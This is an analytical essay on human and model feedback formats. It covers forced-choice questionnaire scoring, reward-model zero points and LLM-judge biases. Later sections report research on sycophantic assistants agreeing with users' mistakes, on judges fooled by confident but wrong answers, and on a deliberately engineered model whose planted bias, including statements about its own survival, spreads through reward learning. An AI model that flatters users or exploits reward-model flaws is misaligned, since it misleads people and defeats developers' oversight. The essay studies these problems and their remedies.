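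Agreement with the user is the hardest feature to match. Suppose a user is wrong about the date of a battle, and one response corrects the date while the other accepts it. Matching on agreement would leave either two responses that correct the user or two that don't. Raters could choose the clearer one, but their choice couldn't teach the model that correcting the mistake is better. It would make more sense to match the two responses on politeness and still have only one correct the date, although a rater who shares the user's mistake may choose the wrong one.

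Matching responses on a feature also doesn't train a reward model to ignore that feature. The model learns only from differences between responses, so pairs of equal length provide no evidence about how much weight it should put on length. If the model already scores long responses higher, the matched pairs won't correct this, and optimisation can still push the AI system towards longer answers.

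To correct w, the developer needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* used such pairs to test judges, by adding silence to recordings. For training, a developer could pad a response with repetition and set the target at a 50% chance of either version winning. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when both versions get the same score, which pushes w towards zero. But with this method the developer, rather than the raters, decides that the extra words are worthless. That is safe for repeated sentences, but harder to justify for a longer explanation that some users may need.

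## What comparisons cannot say: relative scores and the missing zero point

A comparison shows which of two things is better, but not whether either is good. Test designers ran into this problem when they used forced-choice questionnaires to compare applicants, and AI developers run into it when they need to know whether a response is safe to show a user.

### Different people, identical scores

Suppose a questionnaire measures how tidy, sociable and calm people are. Each of its ten blocks has one statement about each trait, and people rank the three statements by how well they fit. The top statement earns 2 points for its trait, the middle one 1 and the bottom one 0. Ann, Ben and Carla always rank the statements in line with their true levels, which run from 1 to 7:

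| Person | True levels (tidy, sociable, calm) | Scores (tidy, sociable, calm) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6, 5, 4 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | 20, 10, 0 |
| Carla | 5, 6, 7 | 0, 10, 20 |

Ann is well above Ben on every trait, but their traits rank in the same order, so they give the same answers and get the same scores. Carla is tidier than Ben but gets 0 for tidiness because she is even more sociable and calm than she is tidy, so an employer going by these scores would hire Ben for a job that needs a tidy worker.

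These scores are ipsative. Everyone's points add up to 30, so a score shows only how a trait compares with the same person's other traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, repeat an older example in which scientists as a group may score low on aesthetic interests only because their theoretical interests are so strong, even if they care about art as much as anyone.

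A fixed total also makes the traits look opposed to one another. If everyone has the same total, the variance of the total is zero. That variance is the sum of the traits' own variances and of the covariances between them, which measure how far two scores rise and fall together. For m traits with the same variance v and an average covariance C:

0 = m * v + m * (m - 1) * C

C = -v/(m - 1)

Dividing by v gives an average correlation of -1/(m - 1), which is -0.5 with three traits and about -0.03 with 30, regardless of the respondents' actual traits. Tidy people may actually be calmer than average, but a three-trait questionnaire scored this way would probably hide it.

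The covariances between the traits and any outside measure we want to predict, such as sales, must also add up to zero. If tidiness goes with higher sales, at least one other trait must appear to go with lower sales.

Reliability also becomes hard to estimate. The usual method checks whether people respond consistently to statements about the same trait. But Ben might rank one tidiness statement first and another last because the second shared its block with statements that described him better. His answers would look inconsistent even though they fit his personality. According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, researchers disagree about whether the usual figures are too high or too low for such tests.

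Brown and Maydeu-Olivares examined a questionnaire for sales and service staff on which 610 people had both rated 128 statements and picked the most and least fitting in each block of four. They averaged each person's standardised scores over the 16 traits. With ratings, these averages ran from -1.56 to 1.44. With simple scoring of the choices, they ran only from -0.13 to 0.12, so nobody could come out high or low overall. Some of the wider spread in the ratings probably came from people who tend to agree with everything, which raises their averages. Because simple scoring of the choices fixes each person's total, it removes the effect of that habit together with any real difference in overall level.

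Simple scores still put people in roughly the same order on each trait as the ratings do, with a correlation that was typically 0.68. One reason is that few people are high or low on nearly all of 16 fairly independent traits, so few profiles are badly distorted.

Most real questionnaires are only partly ipsative. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) combined 49 samples in which people had taken matched forced-choice and rating versions of a test. Correlations between traits were lower in the forced-choice versions, by widely varying amounts. Blocks of equally desirable statements were more likely to produce ipsative scores. Tests that were more ipsative measured the intended traits less well, but their average scores rose less when people faked.

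### How a statistical model recovers a person's level

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that estimate a person's traits from the probability of each answer. The Thurstonian IRT model applies this approach to forced choice.

The first step is to turn each block into pairwise choices. Ranking four statements gives the order within all six pairs. If people mark only the most and least fitting statements, we know the order within five of those pairs, but not the order of the middle two statements.

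Next, the model describes how well a statement fits a person. For statement A, which reflects tidiness:

t_A = μ_A + λ_A * η_tidy + ε_A

Here μ_A is the statement's general appeal, η_tidy is the person's tidiness, and ε_A covers everything else that affects the answer. The loading λ_A shows how strongly the statement reflects the trait. A negative loading means tidy people tend to reject the statement.

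Thurstone's law then says that a person picks A over B when t_A is larger than t_B. If B reflects calmness, this gives:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A - μ_B + λ_A * η_tidy - λ_B * η_calm) / √(ψ_A² + ψ_B²))

ψ_A² and ψ_B² are the variances of the two ε terms, and Φ again converts the result into a probability. Researchers fit this equation to the choices of several hundred people or more, which gives them the appeal, loading and variance of every statement. Finally, they look for the trait levels that best explain each person's choices, taking into account how the traits vary and go together in the population.

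Whether this recovers a person's overall level depends on the loadings. Suppose Ann is one standard deviation above average on both traits and Ben is one below, and that all statements are equally appealing:

| Loadings of A and B | Ann picks A | Ben picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.8 and -0.8 | 97% | 3% |

With equal loadings, no scoring method can recover the difference between Ann and Ben from their choices. The choices provide a little information about it when the loadings are unequal, and a lot when the pair is mixed-keyed, as in the last row (such as a statement about being tidy beside one about being easily upset).

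Bürkner gives a formula for the most that a pair can reveal about the average of someone's two traits:

Information = (λ_A - λ_B)² / (2 - λ_A² - λ_B²)

This comes to 0, 0.08 and 3.56 for the three rows of the table, so it would take about 44 pairs of the second kind to match one mixed pair.

On the sales questionnaire, the model did much of what Brown and Maydeu-Olivares hoped. People's average scores now ranged from -1.22 to 1.03. The average correlation between traits was 0.12, compared with -0.07 under simple scoring and 0.22 for the ratings. Among 219 call-centre workers, simple scoring had made flexibility and persuasiveness look harmful, because they correlated negatively with bonuses (-0.21 and -0.14). With the model, every significant correlation with bonuses was positive. But agreement with the ratings on single traits rose only from 0.68 to 0.70.

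### What the model needs, and where it has failed

All the statements in that questionnaire were positively keyed, so any information about people's overall level had to come from differences between the loadings. Frick found in simulations that scores from the Thurstonian model remain partly ipsative when every statement is positively keyed. Mixing positively and negatively keyed statements largely fixed this, even in questionnaires with other design faults.

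Bürkner shows that in the ideal questionnaire, half of the pairs would be mixed. In an example with five traits and 20 pairs, the typical error in a trait score was 0.37 standard deviations with that design and 0.73 with the best design that had no mixed pairs. These figures are lower limits because they assume that researchers can observe exactly how strongly each person prefers one statement to the other. Mixed pairs are also hard to match for desirability, so a design that is ideal for honest people may fail in hiring.

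One way around this is to measure more traits. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, ran simulations to find out how many are needed. Bürkner reports that with up to 30 traits, questionnaires without mixed pairs became about as accurate on average as those with them. However, if the test's length is fixed, adding traits leaves fewer statements for each one.

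Asking how strongly people prefer a statement also helps. Bürkner estimates that, under fairly realistic conditions with matched pairs, a plain choice keeps only about 13% of the information in the underlying preference, while five response categories keep about 65% and ten keep about 85%. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*, which simulated such graded comparisons, found good reliability and little ipsativity when half the pairs were mixed or when a program chose the best combination of loadings.

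Without mixed pairs, Bürkner's conditions for a reliability above 0.8 are demanding: five response categories, 90 pairs, ten traits (some of them negatively correlated), and high loadings that differ by a medium amount within each pair. Even when average accuracy is acceptable, the largest errors can fall on the people an employer most needs to identify, those who are high or low on every trait.

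Test developers also often estimate loadings from ordinary ratings and then use them to score forced-choice answers, which assumes that the loadings are the same in both formats. Fu and colleagues found that the loadings changed between ratings and pairs, and also when a statement was paired with a different one. They mostly stayed the same when one statement was removed from a block of three and the other two were kept together.

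The most awkward result comes from *Criterion-related Validity of Forced-Choice Personality Measures* (Fisher, Robie and colleagues, 2019), which compared simple scoring with the Thurstonian model on the same answers from 11 groups of marketing and sales staff, about 610 people in all. The study used another 12,018 people to fit the model. Simple scores had an average correlation of 0.25 with job performance, or 0.38 after correcting for imperfect measurement. The model's scores had an average correlation of zero. Simple scoring predicted performance better in 10 of the 11 groups.

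Fisher and colleagues suggest a likely explanation: all 20 blocks in that test contained statements keyed in the same direction. They also suggest that people may have done better in these jobs when their relevant traits stood out from their other traits, which is what an ipsative score measures. This is one commercial test, and several of the groups were very small. But Fisher and colleagues also cite a study of 417 students in which the model predicted no better than simple scoring, even though that questionnaire included blocks that mixed the two keying directions. I would want evidence that a questionnaire predicts real performance before trusting its more sophisticated scores.

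### The missing zero point in a reward model

Reward models have a similar problem, with prompts in place of people. Suppose a user smells gas at home and asks an AI assistant what to do. Response A says to open a window and go back to bed. Response B says to look for the leak with a lighter. Another user asks for a bread recipe and gets two good ones, C and D. Raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and C to D 73% of the time. Two very different reward models fit these choices:

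| Response | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A: open a window and go back to bed | -1 | 3 |
| B: look for the leak with a lighter | -2 | 2 |
| C: the better bread recipe | 3 | 3 |
| D: the other bread recipe | 2 | 2 |

The second reward model differs from the first by a constant c of 4 on the gas question and 0 on the recipe. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so c cancels, and both reward models predict the same choices and have the same loss. The first scores both answers about gas as bad, while the second scores them as high as the recipes. More comparisons between A and B won't show which reward model is right. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, every prompt can have its own c.

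A reward model is a single network, so it will still score A and B at some level. That level might be sensible if the model was trained on other prompts where safe advice beat dangerous advice. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the zero level for each prompt is arbitrary. The comparisons on that prompt don't correct it.

Researchers often set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires all items' scores to add up to zero. If a developer did this for each prompt, A and C would both get 0.5, and B and D would both get -0.5. These scores are ipsative in the same way as Ann's and Ben's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a looser version, in which the developer subtracts a running average from the rewards. Zero then means "about as good as recent responses", so a dangerous response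 could still get zero if the recent ones were just as dangerous.

The missing zero point doesn't matter for much of training. A procedure that picks the best of 64 responses to one prompt picks the same one whatever c is. More generally, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards never changes which of two AI models has the higher average reward. Both models answer every prompt, so both receive the same constants.

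The zero point matters for decisions about a single response, such as whether to show it, block it or send it to a person for review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses like these need an extra calibration step, which converts rewards into probabilities. But a conversion based on the reward alone can't fix the second reward model, because A and C both have a reward of 3 and would get the same probability of being acceptable.

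The choice of responses shown to raters also matters. If they compare only A and B, training will favour going back to bed over searching with a lighter. The right advice is to leave the house and call the gas emergency line, but these comparisons provide no evidence that it is better than both.

### Asking how much better

Comparisons on separate prompts also don't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum describe a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a rival that has better style on two others. If each improvement counts as one win, the rival scores higher.

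Their proof that comparisons can't solve this uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only those comparisons has to select the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

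The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two responses from how often people choose each one. But those percentages can be similar even when the stakes are very different, because nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, just as nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers, for over 25,000 pairs, how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Labelers took roughly 6-10% longer to answer this than to simply choose the better response. For a question about data structures, the worse response was just a spreadsheet error message, and the value of replacing it was 6.34. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the value of replacing the worse one was only 0.13.

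In the most direct test, labelers also said which of two simple models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for training on plain choices. With a full-size language model, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for amounts and 51.1% for choices). But training on amounts did better when the responses differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse when they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). This fits the idea that training on amounts shifts effort from polish to more important errors, though the gain on substance is small.

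Willingness to pay doesn't supply a zero point, however. The amount is the difference between two rewards, so c cancels as before, and a rater could pay a lot to replace a terrible answer with a merely bad one. A rater's general leniency still cancels for the same reason. But the habit of using large or small numbers affects the results again, since some people will offer twice as much as others for everything. Whitfill and Slocum correct for this by dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. The money was also hypothetical, so raters could exaggerate without having to pay more.

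### Letting raters reject both

The simplest way to learn that two responses are both bad is to let raters say so. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments, gave raters the option "Neither response is valid". Its guidelines reserved this option for pairs in which both responses had an overall score of 1 or 2 and were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless.

The standard Bradley-Terry loss has no place for such an answer. A developer could add a term that pushes both rewards below zero:

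Loss = log(1 + exp(r_A)) + log(1 + exp(r_B))

For the gas question, this is about 0.4 under the first reward model and 5.2 under the second, so the two models are no longer equally good and training would move towards the first. But the option only shows that both responses are below a line, not how far below. It also leaves c free on every prompt where no rater uses the option, unless raters can also mark both responses as fine.

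"Both bad" is an absolute rating with two values, so rater leniency can bias it. Suppose A deserves a 2 and B a 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and raters should reject both if neither deserves more than a 2. An accurate rater rejects both, but a rater who scores everything 1.5 points too high sees a 3.5 and a 2.5 and records an ordinary win for A. If raters become more lenient between January and June, fewer pairs will get the label in June even if the responses are just as bad. As in staff appraisals, a strict definition with examples should help.

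### Comparing everything with a fixed response

A developer can also add the same reference response, such as "I can't help with that", to every prompt and set its reward to zero. Raters then compare the other responses with it. If A beats the refusal 27% of the time and B beats it 12% of the time, their rewards are about -1 and -2. If C beats it 95% of the time and D beats it 88% of the time, their rewards are about 3 and 2. This recovers the first reward model from comparisons alone.

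*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) comes close to this design. For each legal question, the candidate responses included declining to answer. A fixed rule ranked declining above any attempt when the documents supplied with the question didn't contain the answer, and below an attempt when they did. The 100 questions, each with six sets of documents, produced 3,600 comparisons, of which 1,220 had a winner and went into training, while the rest were ties. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn that every attempted answer to a question is worse than none, which comparisons among the attempts alone can't show.

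General leniency still cancels here, because the same rater judges both the response and the reference, but a bias for or against the reference itself does not cancel. Suppose raters find refusals irritating and mark them down by 1.5 points. A's reward rises from -1 to 0.5, so A now beats the refusal 62% of the time and looks acceptable. The rewards of all the other responses also rise by 1.5, so the ranking stays the same and can't reveal the bias.

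The quality of the reference also affects what the reward means. A refusal is a good reply to a request for help with a burglary but a poor reply to a request for a poem, so a positive reward shows that a response is better than refusing, not that it is good. If the reference loses nearly every time, the reward is also hard to estimate precisely. Winning 95% of comparisons gives a reward of about 3 and winning 99% gives 4.6, so a few careless answers can change the estimate a lot.

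### Adding a few ratings

The third repair uses comparisons for the order and a small number of ratings for the level. Suppose comparisons alone give A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of -0.5, and raters score A at 2 out of 7. If one point of reward equals one point on the rating scale, adding 1.5 to both rewards gives A a 2 and B a 1. A developer who isn't sure the units match needs ratings of at least two responses of different quality.

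Adding ratings brings back leniency, but it does less damage than in a system built on ratings alone. If the rater is 1.5 points too generous, A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. Both scores are too high, but A is still one point ahead. If raters' leniency and their random error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, one rating typically misses the true level by √2, or about 1.4 points. Averaging four ratings by different people reduces the typical error to about 0.7 points, but it doesn't remove leniency that all the raters share.

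Wording can also affect ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated two requests about interfering with boron controls and safety systems. The requests meant the same thing, but one got 100 out of 100 and the other got 0, apparently because they used different technical terms. An anchor from that annotator could put a whole prompt at the wrong end of the scale. Having annotators rate several wordings of the same item would reveal the problem before the developer relied on the ratings.

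Absolute ratings can help even a developer who trains only on comparisons, because they can show which pairs to keep and the comparisons alone cannot. *AIR* (2025) trained models on pairs with similar gaps but different overall quality, such as 9 against 7 or 3 against 1. The model trained on pairs whose better response scored 8 or more did 9.35 points better on benchmarks than the model trained on pairs whose better response scored 6 or less.

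## Flattery, confidence and length: biases that favour one response

A rater's bias towards flattery affects both formats, as the business plan example showed. We cannot tell from the algebra whether seeing two responses side by side makes that bias stronger.

### Three distractors and four model judges

Tripathi and colleagues tested this on language models acting as judges, which developers often use in place of human raters. Another model rewrote responses to add one of three distractors: assertiveness, prolixity (dense, elaborate wording) or sycophancy. It was told to leave facts and figures alone and not to correct any mistakes. The "sycophantic" rewrites made responses very polite, accommodating and encouraging but didn't make them agree with anything false, so the test covers a pleasing tone rather than the more dangerous kind of sycophancy.

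The judges were four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In a comparison, a judge could pick either response or a tie, and it was given each pair in both orders. In a rating, it scored one response from 1 to 7.

The main test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older models. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, added a distractor to the losing answer, and asked again. If the losing answer now won, they counted a flip. The table shows the average over the four judges.

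| Distractor added to the losing answer | Flips with ratings | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolixity | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Bigger models did no better as a group. Averaged over the three distractors, each judge flipped 32% to 38% of its comparisons and about 9% or 10% of its ratings.

A further test used 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The judges had instructions to assess only whether a response followed the rules, which a program could check. Both the original and the rewritten response followed all three, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two responses identical scores in 85 to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

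The same weakness can distort public rankings of models. Tripathi and colleagues took the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench and made their answers more assertive. Those models rose steeply in a ranking built from comparisons and shifted less in one built from scores.

### Does comparing enlarge the bias, or only reveal it?

Rounded scores can hide a bias that would flip a comparison, so the gap between 35% and 9% doesn't by itself show that comparing makes judges more biased. On a whole-number scale, a bias of less than one point can never turn a loss into a win. If response B lost to response A, its score was at least one point lower than A's. A bonus of less than one point raises B's rounded score by at most one point, so B can at best tie. Comparisons aren't rounded, so a bias of 0.1 is enough to flip a pair whose true gap is 0.05.

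Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score by averaging the seven possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. These averages could take values such as 5.23 or 5.31, so two would rarely be identical. Yet the judges gave identical scores to at least 85% of the equal pairs. The final scores must have been much coarser than the method suggests, perhaps because of rounding.

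OpenAI's o3-mini, which rewrote the answers, may also have tidied up clumsy sentences while making them sound confident, since some of the answers came from much weaker models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 14% of pairwise verdicts changed when the researchers reran the same comparison. Tripathi and colleagues avoided that randomness by reading the model's probabilities directly, but any rewording could still change the verdict on a close pair. The main results don't include a neutral rewrite of the losing answers, which would have shown how many of the flips the distractors themselves caused.

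One of their tests avoids the problem of ties. They took responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules, made only those responses assertive, and checked whether the judge still put the fully compliant response first. A tie didn't count as correct, so a judge couldn't do well by giving coarse scores that hid small differences. The two largest judges were about as accurate as before when they gave scores, but their accuracy fell sharply when they made comparisons, especially if the assertive response had broken only one or two rules. I find this more convincing than the flip rates, although it covers only two judges and one distractor.

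A judge's reluctance to call a tie in a comparison also has a benefit, because it turns small real differences into wins as well as small irrelevant ones. On the 7,000 pairs that Landesberg examined, GPT-5 gave tied scores to 59.8% when it rated the responses separately, but called only 3.9% ties when it compared them. Choosing the higher-scoring response achieved 21% of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice, while choosing by comparison achieved 61%.

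### Responses that look better than they are

Which effect matters more depends on the responses. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested both formats on ordinary and deceptive pairs. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench, with 1,131 human judgments as the standard. In each of the 319 deceptive pairs, one response followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not follow it. Their example is a request for the derivative of 2x² + 5x. One response is just "4x + 5", which is correct, while the other opens with a friendly "Sure!" and gives 2x + 5.

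They also tested a remedy called PrePair. The judge first writes a short assessment of each response without seeing the other one, then uses both assessments to choose between the responses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of four of the judges agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge and type of pair | Separate scores | Comparison | Separate assessments, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
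| GPT-3.5 Turbo, deceptive | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, deceptive | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4, deceptive | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o, deceptive | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ordinary | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Four judges were less accurate when comparing responses than when scoring them separately on deceptive pairs, but more accurate on ordinary pairs. A fifth judge, the small Llama 3.1, was more accurate with scores on both. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared deceptive pairs, it was right on only 36% of them, below the 50% expected by chance.

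Ties can't explain the results on the deceptive pairs. For those pairs, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which were fine enough to separate most responses, and scoring still did better than comparing. So comparing did make these judges easier to fool. On the ordinary pairs they used whole-number scores, and ties may partly explain why ratings did poorly there.

The harm was much smaller for the stronger judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 16 points and GPT-4o lost only 2. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and the study can't show whether the best current judges still have the problem.

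Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse response but chose that response anyway. Separate assessments seemed promising because the judge could find the flaw but gave it too little weight once the more attractive response was in view.

For the weaker judges, assessing the responses separately seems to matter in itself. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of assessments with both responses visible, its accuracy on deceptive pairs rose only from 36.1% to 37.6%, compared with 54.2% when it assessed them separately. GPT-4o reached 86.2% either way, hardly more than with a plain comparison. On ordinary pairs, separate assessment lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points each.

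A developer could try the same thing with people by having raters write a line about each response on its own screen before comparing them. Jeong and colleagues tested only models, but they cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often focused on superficial features. However, employees in the study by Carver and colleagues said relative ratings took an extra step of thought, so it isn't obvious that people compare more carelessly than they rate.

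### What human raters do

Human raters, by contrast, called a tie in 30.9% of their comparisons in the data from Bansal and colleagues, even though the form's instructions were to use that answer sparingly. We can't compare this figure directly with the model results, because these pairs weren't built to be equal and the pairs in the formatting test were. Still, a refusal to call ties looks more like a tendency of certain model judges than a property of pairwise comparisons.

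The disagreement between ratings and comparisons, about 60% of the 500 pairs, breaks down as follows:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same winner | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, comparison gave a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores gave a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Flattery or length could explain some of the opposite winners, but so could chance, since the responses in conflicting pairs tended to be closer in quality.

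Bansal and colleagues say in their summary that people favoured denser responses when rating and accuracy when comparing. In their leading example, the opposite happened. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One response was a short question that broke some of these rules. The other, a long story about an orange, broke nearly all of them and answered its own question. People who scored the responses separately gave the short one a 4 and the story a 2, mostly because of the rules. Two of the three people who compared them chose the story, and one of the two called the short response "kind of boring in comparison".

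The Age of Empires pair, in which the comparison favoured a more detailed copy of the source text, fits the same pattern. Both examples look like what happened to the model judges, who assessed a single response by whether it met the instructions but favoured the more interesting response in a pair. But these two pairs were hand-picked and contradict the paper's own summary, so I wouldn't base a general rule on them in either direction.

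In the pairwise comparisons, chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. Responses rated 7 averaged 48.3 words, and those rated 3 averaged 49.7. Neither format shows a bias towards length here, but the responses were all short, which left little room for padding.

Bansal and colleagues also collected scores from 1 to 7 for both responses in a pair at once. In 58% of 500 pairs, these scores gave a different order from separate scoring. This suggests that seeing the other response changes raters' judgments even when they still give scores. To measure how much, we would need to know how often two rounds of separate scoring disagree.

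Absolute ratings by people are open to sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed either to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently agreeable, or to agree at almost any cost, and the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

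Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one version and rated it afterwards. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the plain one. Because each person used only one version, they couldn't have been distracted by a more pleasant response alongside it. People in this study marked the model down for disagreeing with them, but they didn't rate the most agreeable version significantly higher than the plain one.

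No experiment with human raters appears to have changed only the flattery or agreement in a response and then tested whether its effect depends on the feedback format alone. Some studies use both formats but do not test them against each other. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants gave each of four pieces of advice six scores from 1 to 7 and then ranked all four. The advice came from Reddit users and from OpenAI models, so it differed in much more than tone, and participants always rated before they ranked. It is therefore still unknown whether comparing responses makes human raters more susceptible to flattery. The results from model judges give reason to test this in humans but cannot settle it.

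### How a small preference for agreement grows

The link between sycophancy and human feedback goes back to a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they found sycophancy in several commercial assistants, then looked for its source in existing preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

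Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a preference grows in training. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β * r), where r is its reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses another, this gives:

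new odds of agreeing = old odds * exp(β * reward gap)

If a user gives the wrong year for a battle, an assistant might go along with the mistake 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 0.25. Raters prefer the agreeing response in 62% of comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a reward gap of 0.5. With that preference fixed at 62%, the trained assistant agrees 29% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 4 and 93% when β is 8.

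If an assistant never agrees with the user's mistake, its odds of agreeing are zero, and multiplying them leaves them at zero. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification disappears when the original model gives the correct answer with certainty, whatever the user believes. Better feedback may not prevent amplification in the same way.

Counting how often agreement wins doesn't always show which kind of response the rewards favour on average. Imagine ten pairs, each with an agreeing and a correcting response. Raters prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it would lead to a dangerous overdose. On the reward scale, the first nine pairs add up to about 3.6 and the tenth contributes -4.6, so the average favours correction even though agreement wins in nine of the ten pairs.

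Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour responses that agree with a user's mistake. They wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then had a model write 64 responses to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that endorsed the mistake got the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-reward response from several made the chosen responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

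The same formula applies however the reward model got its scores. If raters give agreeing responses an average of 5.5 and correcting ones 5.0, a reward model trained on those ratings also learns a gap of half a point. A rating format helps only if it makes the original gap smaller.

The choice of rater may matter as much as the format. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like a response because it sounds supportive, or because it agrees with a mistaken belief they share with the user. Shared mistaken beliefs should have the most effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. Their paper doesn't test the conjecture, which applies to either format.

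They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the battle example, the right penalty is 0.5, which closes the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. But agreement is hard to detect reliably. A response can endorse a mistake by what it leaves out, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### When the bias comes with a better answer

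In the cases so far, raters liked the distractor, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a bias can also grow when raters don't care about it, as long as it tends to appear in the better responses.

Researchers deliberately trained a model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with two kinds of response, about equally often: good ones that repeatedly mentioned "AI", and bad ones that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the higher-ranked response contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the lower-ranked one did. A preference for the word itself doesn't explain this difference, because when two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

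Hahm and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Their 20 participants each picked the best and worst of four responses to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, the response picked as best contained the keyword and the one picked as worst didn't. The reverse happened in 1.31% of cases, and this imbalance didn't require any participant to misjudge a response.

A reward model trained on the pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 couldn't distinguish the word "AI" from quality. Given two responses with similar content, it scored the one containing the word higher 76.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. When the team replaced the keyword with praise for Tesla, populist propaganda or statements about the model's own survival, picking the best of several responses produced similar growth.

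Bias can grow even when its link with quality is weak. When the biased responses were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The bias didn't grow when both kinds of response were equally good. Hahm and colleagues engineered the model to show the effect, and they say it is still unknown whether it arises in ordinary training. Still, some qualities that raters want could plausibly come with ones they don't, as when a clear explanation has an overconfident tone.

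The paper attributes the problem partly to comparisons, because they record which response is better but not why. A single overall score doesn't record the reason either. Suppose the good responses contain "AI" and deserve a 6, the bad ones don't contain it and deserve a 3, and a rater scores them all accurately. A reward model can predict those scores perfectly by starting at 3 and adding three points whenever the word appears.

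Better feedback may not be enough to remove a bias. Hahm and colleagues also selected responses with four outside reward models that scored text higher without the keyword when the content was similar. The keyword still became more common, because the responses that contained it were better. To separate the bias from quality, a developer needs good responses without the bias, or pairs of equally good responses that differ in the bias.

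### Scoring each quality separately

A single rating can't show why a rater prefers one response, but separate ratings for different qualities might. For example, a rater could score two reviews of a business plan for accuracy and flattery. Suppose the flattering review gets 4 for accuracy and 6 for flattery, while the plain one gets 5 and 2. A developer who wants accuracy can train on the accuracy scores alone, which rank the plain review first regardless of which one the rater would have preferred overall.

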